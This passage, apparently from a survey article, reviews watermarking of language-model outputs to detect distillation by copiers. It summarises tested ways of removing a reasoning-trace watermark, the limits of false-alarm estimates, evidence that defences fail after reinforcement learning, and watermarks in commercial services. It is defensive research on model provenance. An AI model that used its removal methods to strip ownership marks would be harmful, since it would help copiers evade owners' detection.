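Ma and colleagues tried three ways of removing the mark: deleting the text around every equals sign, rewording the traces, and using a training method designed to strip statistical watermarks from text. The owner could still detect the mark after each, and more easily after rewording. All three also made the surrogate less accurate. Ma and colleagues assumed that the copier didn't know what the mark looked like, and they didn't test a copier who searches for odd phrases that recur in unrelated traces. "x137 = 666" in a tenth of all solutions would be conspicuous.

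The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because each comes from only 100 trials, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A longer random answer than "666" would make an accidental match much less likely. Ma and colleagues also tried asking whether the suspect model had learned from watermarked outputs, with "Yes" as the secret answer. That would be weak evidence in a dispute, because an unmarked model might well give the same answer.

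All these surrogates learned by imitating the victim's text, but developers often train further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) shows that defences which look effective right after distillation can fail after this further training. However, its experiments tested altered and summarised reasoning traces, not watermarks.

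### Use in commercial services

Pan and colleagues describe SynthID-Text, which Google had built into its Gemini chatbots by 2025, as the first text watermark in a production system. Anthropic's watermark for Claude's text is a more recent example. But a watermark that identifies generated text doesn't necessarily pass to a surrogate. In Pan and colleagues' tests, surrogates inherited SynthID-Text only when the tokens it favoured depended on at most one preceding token.

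There is less evidence that commercial providers watermark embeddings. The experiments on EmbMarker, WARDEN, WET and GeoMark all used OpenAI's embeddings, but the researchers added the watermarks themselves, so the results don't indicate that OpenAI watermarks its API responses.
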